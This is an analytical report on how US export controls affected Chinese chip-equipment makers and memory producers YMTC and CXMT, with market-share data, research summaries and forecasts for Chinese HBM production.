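Chinese toolmakers face the same problem as any infant industry. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, and one faulty machine can ruin weeks of work. A factory that can buy from established American or Japanese suppliers therefore has little reason to try a Chinese newcomer's machine, even a cheap one. Without customers, the newcomer can't find its machine's faults, because they only show up in a busy factory.

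Fear of being cut off can lead a factory to buy Chinese machines while it can still get foreign ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that using some Chinese machines costs a factory $5 million a year in spoiled wafers, while losing its foreign supplier with no substitute ready would cost $100 million. The Chinese machines are worth having if the factory puts the yearly chance of a cutoff above 5%. The toolmaker gets money for research and, more importantly, a chance to learn how its machines perform in production.

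The benefits arrive slowly. The deposition toolmaker Piotech usually delivers a machine three to six months after the order, and factories then test it for three to 24 months, according to *半导体设备企业三季报* (张, 2026). On that schedule, a machine that CXMT ordered in January 2025, when Washington widened its DRAM rules, would pass its tests between mid-2025 and mid-2027. A machine not yet designed at the time would take longer.

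The etching specialist AMEC is already gaining a lot of experience from the use of its machines. By June 2026 it had installed more than 8,800 process chambers, the compartments in which its machines treat wafers, on more than 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026).

### What the market-share figures leave out

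Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell at CSIS argue, largely from purchases like these, that the controls may be achieving what decades of industrial policy could not. An estimated $150 billion of public money since 2014 expanded China's chip industry, but Chinese chips met only about 30% of domestic demand in 2025, against a target of 70%. Before the controls, Chinese toolmakers had only 10% to 15% of their home market. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and reached about 40% in etching and deposition.

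The 25% and 35% figures match data from the China Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, reported in TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). Other analysts TrendForce cites put the share at 20% to 30%, up from about 10% three years earlier.

Company accounts fit the lower estimate better. China spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to the industry association SEMI. Naura (China's largest toolmaker), AMEC and Piotech together took in roughly 54 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), or about 15% of the market, based on partial-year figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. Chinese toolmakers' total share could reach 35% only if all the others sold more than these three combined.

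Some of the jump in 2025 may reflect falling foreign sales. Rhodium Group found that Chinese factories had been hoarding the best foreign tools available to them. The average price of imported lithography systems rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024, while ASML's average price worldwide, excluding EUV, rose by about 20%. Hoarding on that scale held down Chinese toolmakers' share, which would have recovered once the hoarding eased even if their own sales had not grown.

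Most importantly for HBM, CSIS accepts that the gains probably came mainly from equipment for mature chips. It cites Naura, which reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. This would explain why Zakaria's estimates for advanced etching and for deposition are about 15% at most, far below 40%.

### Chinese tools in memory factories

The effect of the restrictions on Chinese toolmakers should be clearest at YMTC, because it has been on the Entity List since 2022. Piotech doubled its share of one type of deposition machine on YMTC's NAND lines to 30%, according to Catenaa's *China surpasses targets in domestic semiconductor equipment production*, though Catenaa is a minor outlet. An expert told China Daily in February 2026 that Naura had become a key supplier of etching machines for a Chinese company's advanced memory chips. Leadmicro, a smaller maker of deposition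 machines, increased its chip-tool revenue by 90% to 998 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026. 中金在线's *微导纳米2026年三季报* (2026) links the growth partly to new memory factories.

CXMT had less reason to switch to Chinese machines. It was never put on the Entity List, and Rhodium Group described it in December 2024 as a major customer of Western toolmakers. The departure of its American engineers a few months later must have made Chinese machines more attractive. However, none of the market-share figures is for an HBM line. The closest evidence is that AMEC and Naura sell machines for through-silicon vias and that, according to 证券时报's *订单规模扩大 半导体设备商业绩频报喜* (2026), Naura reports a growing share in bonding machines.

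Orders are now growing faster than deliveries. AMEC's order book exceeded 18 billion yuan in mid-2026, and its delivery schedule ran into 2027. Yet third-quarter revenue rose only 1.3% from a year earlier at Naura and 1.8% at Piotech. Naura blamed some late deliveries on a shortage of certain materials, and Li (2026) warns in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* that missing components could delay revenue across the industry. Piotech's slowdown may be weaker evidence of shortages, since the stockbroker Everbright Securities attributes it to a strong quarter the year before and a different mix of machines.

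Profits can also mislead. Piotech's rose by 337% in the first nine months, but mostly because its financial investments gained value. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that nine of ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by 14% to 49% in the first half of 2026, mostly without a matching rise in gross margins. Charles Shi, an analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*, blames this on Chinese toolmakers undercutting one another. Low prices help CXMT today but leave toolmakers less money for research. Even so, Naura's research budget grew by 17% in the first nine months of 2026.

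### What studies of Chinese companies have found

In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 US export control rule on goods with military uses. The US government had dropped some products from the draft rule, so the researchers could compare Chinese importers of the restricted products with Chinese importers of the dropped ones. They also compared Chinese suppliers of the two groups of products. These suppliers are in the position most like that of Naura and AMEC.

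The other main studies look at companies on the Entity List. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) counts patents, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses company accounts, and *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) looks mainly at research spending.

| Study | Affected companies | Comparison group | Main effects | What it measures |
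|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, importers | Importers of restricted goods (10,382 companies including the comparison group) | Importers of goods dropped from the rule | Research spending +49%, patents +41%, sales −3% | Mainly effort |
| Liu and colleagues, suppliers | 1,321 Chinese suppliers of restricted goods | 677 suppliers of dropped goods | Patents related to restricted goods +361% | Research output |
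| Cao and colleagues | 182 companies on the Entity List | Companies in the same sector with similar patent records | Patents −10%, or −14% adjusted for quality | Research output |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 companies on the Entity List | Similar unlisted companies | Revenue −58%, employees −33%, assets −36% | Results |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Companies on the Entity List with shares traded in Shanghai or Shenzhen | Similar traded companies | No significant change in research spending; subsidies +23% | Effort and state support |

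The 361% rise in suppliers' patents supports the idea that controls build up domestic toolmakers, but it started from a very low base, going from about two related patents a year per hundred suppliers to about nine. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from tax records for 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that became a supplier because it had developed a substitute would be in the sample, while one that tried and failed might not, so the effect could be overstated. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology.

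Cao and colleagues found that sanctioned companies patented less, and that the whole decline came from those that had worked with American inventors. But patenting rose modestly among Chinese companies in the fields whose technology the sanctioned fields draw on, which offers some support for the idea that restrictions build up domestic suppliers. Investors also seem to expect Chinese suppliers to gain. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that when Chinese companies joined the Entity List, their Chinese suppliers' shares did 3.48% better than expected and their American suppliers' shares did 2.93% worse.

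The 58% fall in revenue that Albertson and colleagues found is a poor guide to how toolmakers fare. Naura's revenue grew by 15% in the first nine months of 2026, even though Washington had put it on the Entity List in December 2024. Toolmakers on the list lose access to American parts, but unlike most listed companies they also gain business, because their customers are losing access to American machines.

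The findings on research spending conflict. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that companies' research intensity rose by about 17% in the year after they were added to the list. Hayakawa and Yang object that intensity, which they measure as research spending divided by assets, rises when a company shrinks. They found that assets fell by about 6%, which would raise intensity by about 6% even if research spending stayed the same. That could explain only part of a 17% rise, and the fall in assets disappeared when they used another method. Still, they are right that a higher ratio does not prove that a company spent more on research.

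Together, the studies make it likely that controls lead suppliers to do more research, while the companies the US targets directly tend to do worse. None tests whether the suppliers' products became good enough to replace foreign ones, which is what matters to CXMT.

### Whether the controls did what subsidies could not

The timing supports CSIS's argument. Chinese toolmakers' market share stayed low through 2021, after seven years of heavy state support, and then more than doubled. American toolmakers also told CSIS researchers in 2025 that Chinese customers were designing American equipment out of their production lines, and that the toolmakers' own sales in China were growing much more slowly as a result. Although these companies have an interest in looser controls, they also know their customers.

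Even so, the controls could help Chinese toolmakers find buyers only because earlier subsidies had helped create the products. Naura dates from 2001 and AMEC from 2004, so factories had Chinese etching machines to turn to when the controls came. Without those machines, worried factories could only have hoarded more foreign ones.

Beijing also reportedly requires chipmakers to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers before it will approve a factory expansion (van Gerven, 2026, *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*). A factory under that rule would buy Chinese machines whether or not it feared losing access to foreign ones. If the controls prompted the rule, they are partly responsible for those purchases, but Beijing had wanted self-reliance since 2014 and might have adopted a similar rule anyway.

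Market growth explains much of the rest. Rhodium Group found that sales at China's five largest listed toolmakers had grown at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of nine consecutive quarters up to 2024, while foreign toolmakers were also selling record amounts to China. Naura's revenue rose about sixfold between 2020 and 2025. If the Chinese share of the market rose from 12.5% to 30% over those years, switching from foreign tools would have multiplied Naura's revenue by roughly 2.4. The remaining factor of 2.5 would have come from growth in the market, or from Naura outgrowing its Chinese rivals. In 2026 the memory shortage added to demand for tools by giving CXMT the money and the reason to expand.

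CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that Chinese companies, including Naura, have also come to lead the market for solar-cell manufacturing equipment, which the United States never restricted. It attributes the difference between the solar and chip equipment industries mainly to the much greater complexity of chipmaking tools. So Chinese toolmakers would probably have gained ground in the simpler kinds of chip equipment anyway. The controls most likely brought those gains forward by a few years, which is a weaker claim than saying they achieved what subsidies could not.

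### Where substitution has stalled

Chinese toolmakers have made little progress in lithography. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that between 2019 and 2024 China's market share rose by eight percentage points in both dry etching tools and machines that polish wafers flat, while ASML and the Japanese company Nikon kept control of lithography. According to the research firm Yole Group, foreign suppliers also still dominate high-end measuring machines and ion implanters, which fire atoms into silicon to change how it conducts. The Chinese inspection-tool company Skyverse lost 95 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, although its losses were shrinking.

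Fear of a cutoff helps Chinese toolmakers less in lithography because a factory can only learn from a machine that nearly works. A mediocre etching machine can be used for one undemanding step and improved from there, but a lithography machine that prints lines in slightly the wrong place spoils the whole chip. Chinese factories also have hundreds of foreign immersion DUV machines and can still buy older models, so they have little reason to struggle with a domestic one. They have no foreign source of EUV machines, but there is no usable Chinese one either. CSIS cites reports that a Shenzhen laboratory has built an EUV prototype with help from former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines. Chip production would require machines that run reliably all day and a supply of parts to build more of them.

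Better Chinese tools could start to help CXMT make HBM from about 2027, when the slowest tests of machines ordered in early 2025 should be ending. They would help mainly with etching, deposition and perhaps bonding. But without the controls, CXMT would have bought the foreign machines, so a Chinese machine that works equally well only gives CXMT what it would have had years earlier. To end up better off than it would have been without the controls, CXMT would need Chinese machines that are better, much cheaper or quicker to get than the foreign ones. Cheaper is plausible, since Naura already gives discounts to customers that buy in bulk. The surer benefit is protection against the next round of restrictions. If Washington and its allies stopped servicing foreign machines in China, CXMT could keep more of its etching and deposition going with Chinese equipment, but it would still depend on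 ASML's machines to print its chips.

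## What China's catch-up in NAND and DRAM shows

China has caught up in memory before. YMTC reached the front of the NAND industry six years after it started, and CXMT became the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker within ten years of starting. Wang expects the controls to slow China's HBM production but still cites both companies as a reason not to underestimate China.

YMTC's experience is a better guide than CXMT's to how US controls might affect China's HBM production. CXMT did most of its catching up with foreign tools and has never been on the Entity List, so its success is weak evidence about companies that can't get such tools. YMTC has been on the list since December 2022. It lost roughly two years, then recovered, and now has a larger market share than before it was listed. But YMTC makes NAND, which depends mostly on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest,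 while HBM also needs increasingly fine lithography.

### How YMTC reached the front

Factories make modern NAND by depositing hundreds of thin layers and etching narrow holes down through them. A memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a layer. Adding layers increases storage without the need to print finer lines, so the number of layers is the usual measure of progress.

YMTC started in Wuhan in 2016, which was good timing. The leading manufacturers were only then moving from single-layer to stacked NAND, according to *YMTC's Xtacking 3.0, first to 200+ layers* (2022) by TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them. YMTC skipped single-layer NAND and began with a 32-layer product. It announced a 64-layer chip in 2018 and had it in full production by 2020, when the leaders had passed 90 layers. YMTC first produced 128-layer chips in 2021 and 232-layer chips in 2022, according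 to Caixin Global (2026).

In its Xtacking design, YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and the circuits that control them on another, then joins the two by hybrid bonding. Chen (2026), in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, credits the design with denser storage and faster data transfer. Using separate wafers also lets YMTC choose the best process for each, but it has to pay for a second wafer and master a difficult bonding step.

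In November 2022 TechInsights found YMTC's 232-layer chip in a solid-state drive already on sale. It was the first NAND with more than 200 layers that TechInsights had seen on the market. According to a separate TechInsights analysis, Micron had just begun shipping its own 232-layer drives, Samsung had samples, and SK Hynix was still developing a 238-layer chip.

YMTC was still a small supplier. Clarke's *YMTC could be out of 3D-NAND by 2024, says TrendForce* puts its 2022 output at 105,000 wafers, presumably per month. Its share of world NAND output was probably about 6%, judging from the forecasts in TrendForce's *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024* (2022). TrendForce cut YMTC's expected growth by 25 percentage points and the expected world surplus by 1.3% of demand. That share would explain the smaller surplus if TrendForce changed nothing else.

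### What the Entity List cost YMTC

Washington put YMTC on the Entity List on 15 December 2022, two months after it restricted tools for making advanced NAND. US officials feared that YMTC would pass American technology to Huawei and the surveillance company Hikvision, according to *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector* (Alper, 2022). The South China Morning Post reported that the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research had to stop selling to YMTC and servicing its machines. YMTC therefore lost Lam's help with etching and deposition, the most important steps in making NAND.

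TrendForce thought YMTC might have to give up stacked NAND by 2024. It had originally expected the company's output to grow by 60% in 2023, then lowered that forecast to 18%. After the listing, it predicted a 7% fall, which would leave output 42% below the original forecast. Apple also shelved a plan to buy YMTC's memory, and foreign PC makers stopped testing its drives.

For a while these predictions looked right. YMTC was laying off up to 10% of its nearly 6,000 employees in early 2023, according to Silicon UK's *Blacklisted China Chip Giant YMTC Cuts 'Hundreds' Of Staff*. Its second plant was due to start up in late 2022, but when a reporter visited in 2023, workers had not begun installing the chipmaking equipment and nobody at the site knew when the plant would open, according to Communications Today.

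YMTC's technology also slipped, though not immediately. In July 2023 it launched a 232-layer chip that stored four bits in each cell, the densest NAND then on sale according to TechInsights' *China Does It Again*. YMTC had probably done most of the development before the listing. The next generation had only 160 working layers, "1 Step Forward, 70 Layers Back" according to TechInsights' *YMTC's Memory Developments Highlight China's Strong Position*.

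The 160-layer chip had 31% fewer layers than the 232-layer chip, but its density was only about 15% lower at the same number of bits per cell, mainly because YMTC packed the holes closer together. The 160-layer chip held 12.66 gigabits per square millimetre at three bits per cell. The 232-layer chip held 19.8 at four bits per cell, equivalent to about 14.9 at three. Fewer layers also mean shallower holes, which are easier to etch, so the design would have suited a factory that had lost Lam's support. TechInsights' *YMTC's New Xtacking4.0* raises the question of whether YMTC had found a way around the US ban, but no published evidence shows why it chose fewer layers.

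The listing also made YMTC spend more. Its shareholders, including the Big Fund, put in 50 billion yuan ($7 billion). The company spent about that much in a year to overcome the sanctions and then raised several billion dollars more, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Chipmaker YMTC Spent $7 Billion to Overcome U.S. Sanctions*. YMTC's effort rose sharply in 2023 while its new plant had no chipmaking tools.

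### YMTC's recovery

Some of the effort went into replacing American machines. The South China Morning Post's sources described a secret project, named Wudangshan, in which YMTC worked with Chinese toolmakers to produce its 232-layer chips.

By early 2025 YMTC had a chip with about 270 working layers and more than 20 gigabits per square millimetre, according to Silicon UK's *YMTC Achieves Memory Breakthrough In Spite Of US Sanctions*. heise online's *YMTC* reported that the company once again had the densest NAND on the market, ahead of Samsung and SK Hynix.

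YMTC's sales also recovered. Its share of world NAND shipments passed 10% in the first quarter of 2025 and reached 13% in the third, according to a DigiTimes report relayed in *YMTC rockets to 13% shipment share in NAND Flash* (NewMaxx, 2026). Chinese phone and notebook brands were using more of its memory, partly because it cost 10% to 20% less than foreign NAND and partly because the government favoured local components. *Server-Led eSSDs Hit 48% of NAND Shipments; YMTC Enters Global Top Three* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) ranks YMTC third in the world in the second quarter of 2026, with a 14% share. Chen attributes a higher figure, 16.5%, to Counterpoint.

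| | Late 2022 | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the newest chip | 232 | 160, then about 270 | 267, with more than 300 in development |
| Wafers per month | 105,000 | About 130,000 around 2025 | 160,000 to 200,000 |
| Share of world NAND shipments | About 6% (estimate) | 13% in late 2025 | 14% |
| Customers abroad | Apple and PC makers preparing to buy | Orders cancelled or on hold | Few, with most sales in China |

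Caixin Global puts YMTC's 2026 capacity at 160,000 wafers a month, while Reuters' sources put it at 200,000. TrendForce reports that YMTC planned 100,000 wafers a month for each phase of its site, so the first two plants may have room for 200,000 but equipment installed for only 160,000.

YMTC's third plant is due to start production at the end of 2026, and Reuters' sources said more than half of its equipment is Chinese, including critical tools for stacking layers. They expected the plant to reach 50,000 wafers a month in 2027 and eventually 100,000. YMTC also wants to build two more plants of the same size.

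YMTC's recovery began before the memory shortage, which then greatly increased its profits. The company first made a profit in 2024, according to TrendForce's *YMTC Eyes Record RMB 33B STAR Market IPO Fundraising* (2026), and Caixin Global reports that its parent's revenue more than doubled that year. Supply became tight only in the second half of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, YMTC's average NAND price was 173% above the 2025 average, and its parent made a profit of 33.4 billion yuan, as Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters. The parent has since applied to raise 33 billion yuan in Shanghai.

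YMTC also benefited because Samsung, the largest NAND supplier, partly neglected the market. Samsung's share of shipments fell from 32% in the second quarter of 2024 to 25% two years later because it prioritized more profitable DRAM, according to Counterpoint Research.

### How long the delay was

Before the listing, TrendForce had expected YMTC to process 145,000 wafers a month in 2023. The company was still processing about 130,000 around 2025. If Caixin Global's figure of 160,000 for August 2026 is right, YMTC reached the expected level two or three years late. Reuters' higher figure would make the delay somewhat shorter.

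The listing may not have caused all of YMTC's setbacks. TrendForce was already forecasting a NAND surplus for 2023, so YMTC might have slowed its expansion anyway. TechInsights also doubted in 2022 that YMTC could keep up its pace, because each new generation cost much more to develop and the company didn't earn enough to pay for it. But a surplus doesn't explain why KLA and Lam stopped servicing YMTC's machines or why Apple cancelled its plan.

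The delay in technology was probably similar. YMTC introduced new generations in 2021 and 2022, but it did not exceed the 232 layers it had reached by then until early 2025, and then only by about 16%. Its rivals also slowed, but less. SK Hynix was mass-producing 321-layer NAND by around 2025, 38% more layers than the leaders had in 2022.

The listing might have made YMTC less vulnerable, because the company has learned to use Chinese etching and deposition machines. But it still imports its lithography machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*. The MATCH Act, the bill that would restrict the sale and servicing of foreign machines, names YMTC and would also bar sales of cryogenic (very low temperature) etching systems. YMTC therefore recovered under controls that still allowed it important foreign supplies.

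### YMTC's move towards HBM

YMTC is trying to enter DRAM. It has sent samples of low-power DRAM, the kind used in phones, to customers and expects their verdict by the end of 2026, according to Reuters. Tom's Hardware reports that half of the third plant's capacity will go to DRAM, but Reuters' sources said the amount would depend on how well the DRAM turned out. At half, the plant would process about 25,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2027 and 50,000 at full capacity, compared with roughly 350,000 at CXMT at the end of 2026.

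YMTC could help Chinese HBM sooner through its bonding experience. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production* (2025) cites a DigiTimes report that YMTC was exploring a partnership with CXMT, in which YMTC would contribute hybrid bonding and CXMT the DRAM. Foreign companies take YMTC's bonding technology seriously. According to Korean media reports cited by Chen, Samsung has licensed YMTC's hybrid-bonding patents and SK Hynix was in talks to do so. YMTC is also suing Micron for infringing its patents.

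The licence is good evidence that YMTC can be ahead of foreign rivals in a technology HBM makers will need. But it does little to show that export controls encourage invention, because YMTC unveiled Xtacking in 2018, when it could still buy American tools.

NAND is also easier to bond than HBM because YMTC joins only two wafers, which it can bond whole. Every die on one wafer joins the die opposite it, whether or not both work. If 90% of the dies on each wafer work, 81% of the pairs do. An eight-layer HBM stack has nine dies, including the base die. If YMTC bonded nine whole wafers at the same yield, only about 39% of the stacks would work. An HBM maker therefore has to cut up the wafers, test the dies and bond only the good ones. Cutting leaves particles that can ruin a hybrid bond, and the machine has to position every die separately. YMTC knows how to prepare surfaces and align contacts,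 but it would have to learn to keep the cut dies clean and bond them individually.

HBM3E doesn't need hybrid bonding, so YMTC's expertise in it can't help much with CXMT's current product. YMTC has also agreed to sell control of Wuhan Xinxin (XMC), its subsidiary with HBM packaging equipment. The two companies can still work together, but YMTC can no longer count on having the packaging in-house.

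### How CXMT caught up in DRAM

CXMT had a foreign design to start from. It came from Qimonda, a German company that was Europe's leading DRAM maker until it went bankrupt in 2009. Wang and colleagues report that Polaris, a Canadian-owned firm, bought about 7,000 of Qimonda's patents and patent applications in 2015 for around 30 million euros, and that CXMT licensed a large set of them in December 2019. CXMT's leaders once said they had also obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents.

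The most valuable part of this inheritance was a memory cell with a buried wordline. Qimonda placed the wordline, the wire that switches a row of cells on and off, in a trench in the silicon instead of running it across the surface. This cut the cell's area by a quarter, from 8F² to 6F², and reduced leakage. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron use the same basic arrangement today, so CXMT did not have to switch designs later and instead shrank Qimonda's 46-nanometre cell step by step.

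Engineers can't learn how to raise yields in a working factory from patents and documents, so CXMT hired people who already knew how. Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years developing memory at Qimonda and its predecessors, moved to Hefei as a consultant. Ping Er-xuan, a CXMT vice-president, had worked at Micron, SanDisk and the toolmaker Applied Materials. Some engineers from Qimonda's research centre in Xi'an also joined, and dozens of South Korean engineers have reportedly worked at CXMT. The city of Hefei covered CXMT's losses while its staff learned.

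CXMT had access to foreign tools for most of this time. It began with DDR4, the previous standard for PC and server memory, and was making DDR5 by the end of 2024. It still received some American machines after the October 2022 rules, and American engineers stayed until early 2025. According to 3DTested, even after they left, only about 20% of CXMT's equipment was Chinese, a much smaller share than at YMTC.

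CXMT's sales have grown mostly since the controls tightened. Its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5% in the third quarter of 2025 to 9% a year later, according to Counterpoint Research figures that Chen cites. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three*, puts the share at 10% in the second quarter of 2026. But memory factories use their machines for years, and much of this growth came from equipment that CXMT had bought earlier and from higher prices. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT shipped only 11% more bits than in the previous quarter, while its average price rose by about 57%.

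### How far CXMT still trails in DRAM

CXMT supplied 9% of the world's DRAM bits in 2025, and Wang and colleagues expect it to supply 12% in 2027. They put its 2025 share of wafer capacity at 13% in one place and 11% in another, so each CXMT wafer yielded between a fifth and a third fewer bits than a rival's. The gap for the same type of DRAM is probably larger, because rivals use many of their wafers for HBM, which yields fewer bits per wafer.

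Low output per wafer is one reason CXMT's DDR5 costs over 30% more per bit to make than its rivals'. Because of the shortage, CXMT still made a large profit in early 2026 while charging only 5% to 10% less than the leading companies. In 2024, before prices soared, its gross margin was minus 4.7%. A merchant at a Shenzhen electronics market told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that CXMT's memory could cost more than Samsung's because supply was tight, not because its quality was better (*CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*, 2026).

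CXMT is also about five years behind in its manufacturing process. In September 2026 it announced mass production on its fifth-generation process, which Wang and colleagues consider equivalent to the 1α process that Micron introduced in 2021.

That new process is the most informative part of CXMT's record because it arrived after the American engineers left. CXMT took about two years to move up from its fourth generation. The leaders averaged about two years per step from 1α to 1γ, so CXMT has roughly kept pace under tighter controls but has not caught up. CXMT claims the new process produces at least 50% more chips per wafer, which would help reduce costs. But CXMT probably relied on stockpiled American machines and the Japanese and Dutch ones it can still buy, and it has reached the last few generations that Micron made without EUV.

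### What carries over to HBM

Judging by the NAND and DRAM cases, the controls are unlikely to stop Chinese HBM altogether. In 2022 TrendForce had good reasons to think YMTC might leave stacked NAND, but it underestimated how much money the state would provide and how quickly YMTC could change its designs and suppliers. A forecast that CXMT will fail at HBM could be wrong for the same reasons. But YMTC and CXMT are survivors, and Fujian Jinhua, a DRAM maker that Washington cut off in 2018 before it reached mass production, never became a significant supplier.

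CXMT has some advantages that YMTC lacked in 2023. It isn't on the Entity List, it earns enormous profits, and its Chinese HBM customers can't lawfully buy from foreign competitors. YMTC lost Apple as a customer and had to win back others that US rules left free to buy Samsung's NAND.

The differences in technology matter more, and most of them put CXMT at a disadvantage. A NAND maker can use the same lithography for 128, 232 or more than 300 layers if its etching machines can cut clean holes through the whole stack. Tom's Hardware reports that Naura already supplies etching tools for chips with more than 300 layers. A DRAM maker needs smaller cells in each generation, so CXMT can't work around its lack of EUV for long. Its 4F² design may postpone the problem, but YMTC never faced a comparable one.

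YMTC was level with the leaders in NAND when Washington cut it off. It had a finished 232-layer design and a trained workforce, and it needed to keep producing. CXMT, by contrast, was years behind in HBM and had little experience making it when the December 2024 ban arrived. It also has no bankrupt HBM maker to learn from, since the companies with the best methods are still competing with it.

HBM is also improving faster than NAND. The leaders' NAND layer counts rose by 38% between 2022 and about 2025, or roughly 11% a year. The bandwidth of a leading HBM stack grew by 26% to 37% a year between 2022 and 2026. While Samsung was neglecting NAND for more profitable memory, all three leading HBM makers have been investing heavily in it.

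YMTC was delayed by about two years, but its output then made a real recovery. That is a reasonable precedent for HBM3E and perhaps HBM4, which CXMT can make without EUV, but a poor one for HBM4E and later generations, for which CXMT would need finer DRAM and better base dies. For those generations, CXMT's own history in DRAM suggests that its sales in China could grow while its products remain several years behind the leaders'.

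| | NAND (YMTC) | DRAM (CXMT) | HBM (mainly CXMT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | Good until late 2022, then very limited for American tools; EUV unnecessary | Good until 2022, partly restricted until early 2025, tighter since; no EUV | Same as for CXMT's DRAM, plus limits on tools for through-silicon vias; bonding machines still available |
| Starting gap | Small, because stacked NAND was new; about one generation in 2020 and none in late 2022 | Large; CXMT began in 2016 with designs from a company that failed in 2009 | Six to eight years in December 2024, by the dates of HBM2 production |
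| Speed of the leaders | Layers up about 11% a year since 2022 | A new process about every two years | Bandwidth up 26% to 37% a year since 2022 |
| Protected demand | Some official preference for Chinese parts, but foreign NAND stayed on sale | Similar to NAND, with a worldwide shortage since 2025 | Strong, because the US bans sales of foreign HBM |
| Outcome by late 2026 | 14% of world shipments after a delay of roughly two years | 9% to 10% of world revenue; about five years behind in process, with costs more than 30% higher | Limited production of HBM3E, with reported yields of 20% to 40% |

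## Estimating the net effect from forecasts, dates and output

YMTC's setback is visible in its production record, but CXMT was making almost no HBM when the ban arrived, so anyone estimating its delay has to guess what it would have made without the controls. A reasonable guess is that the product control and the tool control together delayed CXMT's first volume production of HBM3E by about six months, though the true effect could be anything from six months sooner to eighteen months later than without the controls.

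### What forecasters expected and what happened

| Forecast | When made | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT could ship HBM3E by mid-2025 (SemiAnalysis) | January 2024 | First small-scale production reported in August 2026 |
| CXMT needs six to eight years to match the best HBM of 2024 (Wang) | December 2024 | CXMT makes HBM3E, but it performs more like HBM3 |
| HBM3 in mass production in the first half of 2026 (Wang) | April 2025 | Missed |
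| HBM3E in mass production in 2027 (Hyundai Motor Securities) | By April 2025 | Limited production reportedly began in November 2026 |
| Shanghai packaging plant open by the end of 2025 (DIGITIMES) | 2025 | Due at the end of 2026 |
| Seven million units of Chinese HBM in 2026 (AI Frontiers) | February 2026 | Probably under one million stacks |

Forecasts of when CXMT would first make a given generation of HBM have been wrong in both directions. SemiAnalysis's forecast was at least fourteen months too early. In December 2024 Wang forecast six to eight years, or 2030 to 2032, which was far too pessimistic. In April 2025 Wang still thought it unlikely that CXMT would bring HBM3E to market by 2026. Every forecast of volume or factory openings in the table was too optimistic.

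CXMT's HBM3 and HBM3E dates are best read together. The company sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, according to Wccftech's *China CXMT ships out pivotal HBM3 samples to Huawei*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* relayed a Korean report that CXMT was on track to make HBM3 by the end of 2026, and Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later reported that the project had slipped to the second half of 2026. In June Wang and colleagues suggested that CXMT might skip HBM3, partly because its customers wanted something more competitive for 2027. If CXMT moved engineers from HBM3 to HBM3E, its delay is smaller than the missed HBM3 date suggests, and so is the progress implied by the early HBM3E date.

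The name "HBM3E" also covers products with a wide range of speeds. According to Tom's Hardware, the standard allows up to 1.23 terabytes a second per stack, compared with about 0.82 for HBM3. At the Semicon China trade fair in 2026, the Chinese packaging company JCET showed an HBM3E design with a target speed of 0.96 terabytes a second, according to Wccftech. That would be 17% faster than HBM3 but 22% below the HBM3E maximum. CXMT has not published a speed for its own stacks.

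"Production" can also refer to different stages. The Information reported on 31 August what the chip industry calls risk production, in which the manufacturer starts making a product before customers have approved it and bears the loss if they don't. CXMT planned to expand in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips*. Downing found no volume production in late November, while Morgan Stanley dates mass production to that month. Both can be right if CXMT had started its production lines but had shipped very little.

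Morgan Stanley's date still deserves some caution, because the 2024 reports that CXMT was mass-producing HBM2, including Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*, were probably premature. Sales figures are not yet useful, because CXMT's share of world HBM revenue was too small to register in the second quarter of 2026. Popa cites Counterpoint Research's shares for that quarter as 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron, which add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

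### Why a missed forecast does not measure the controls

Some or all of the fourteen months between SemiAnalysis's date and the first reported production may reflect an overly optimistic forecast rather than a delay caused by the December 2024 controls. HBM is hard to make even with access to every tool on the market. By April 2025 Samsung had spent about two years trying to get its HBM3E through Nvidia's qualification tests, as Wang notes, and no export control was holding Samsung back.

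A forecast also accounts for controls the forecaster already knows about. By January 2024 the first limits on DRAM tools had been in force for fifteen months, and SemiAnalysis presumably allowed for them. If CXMT had shipped HBM3E on the forecast date, those earlier limits could still have delayed it by a year.

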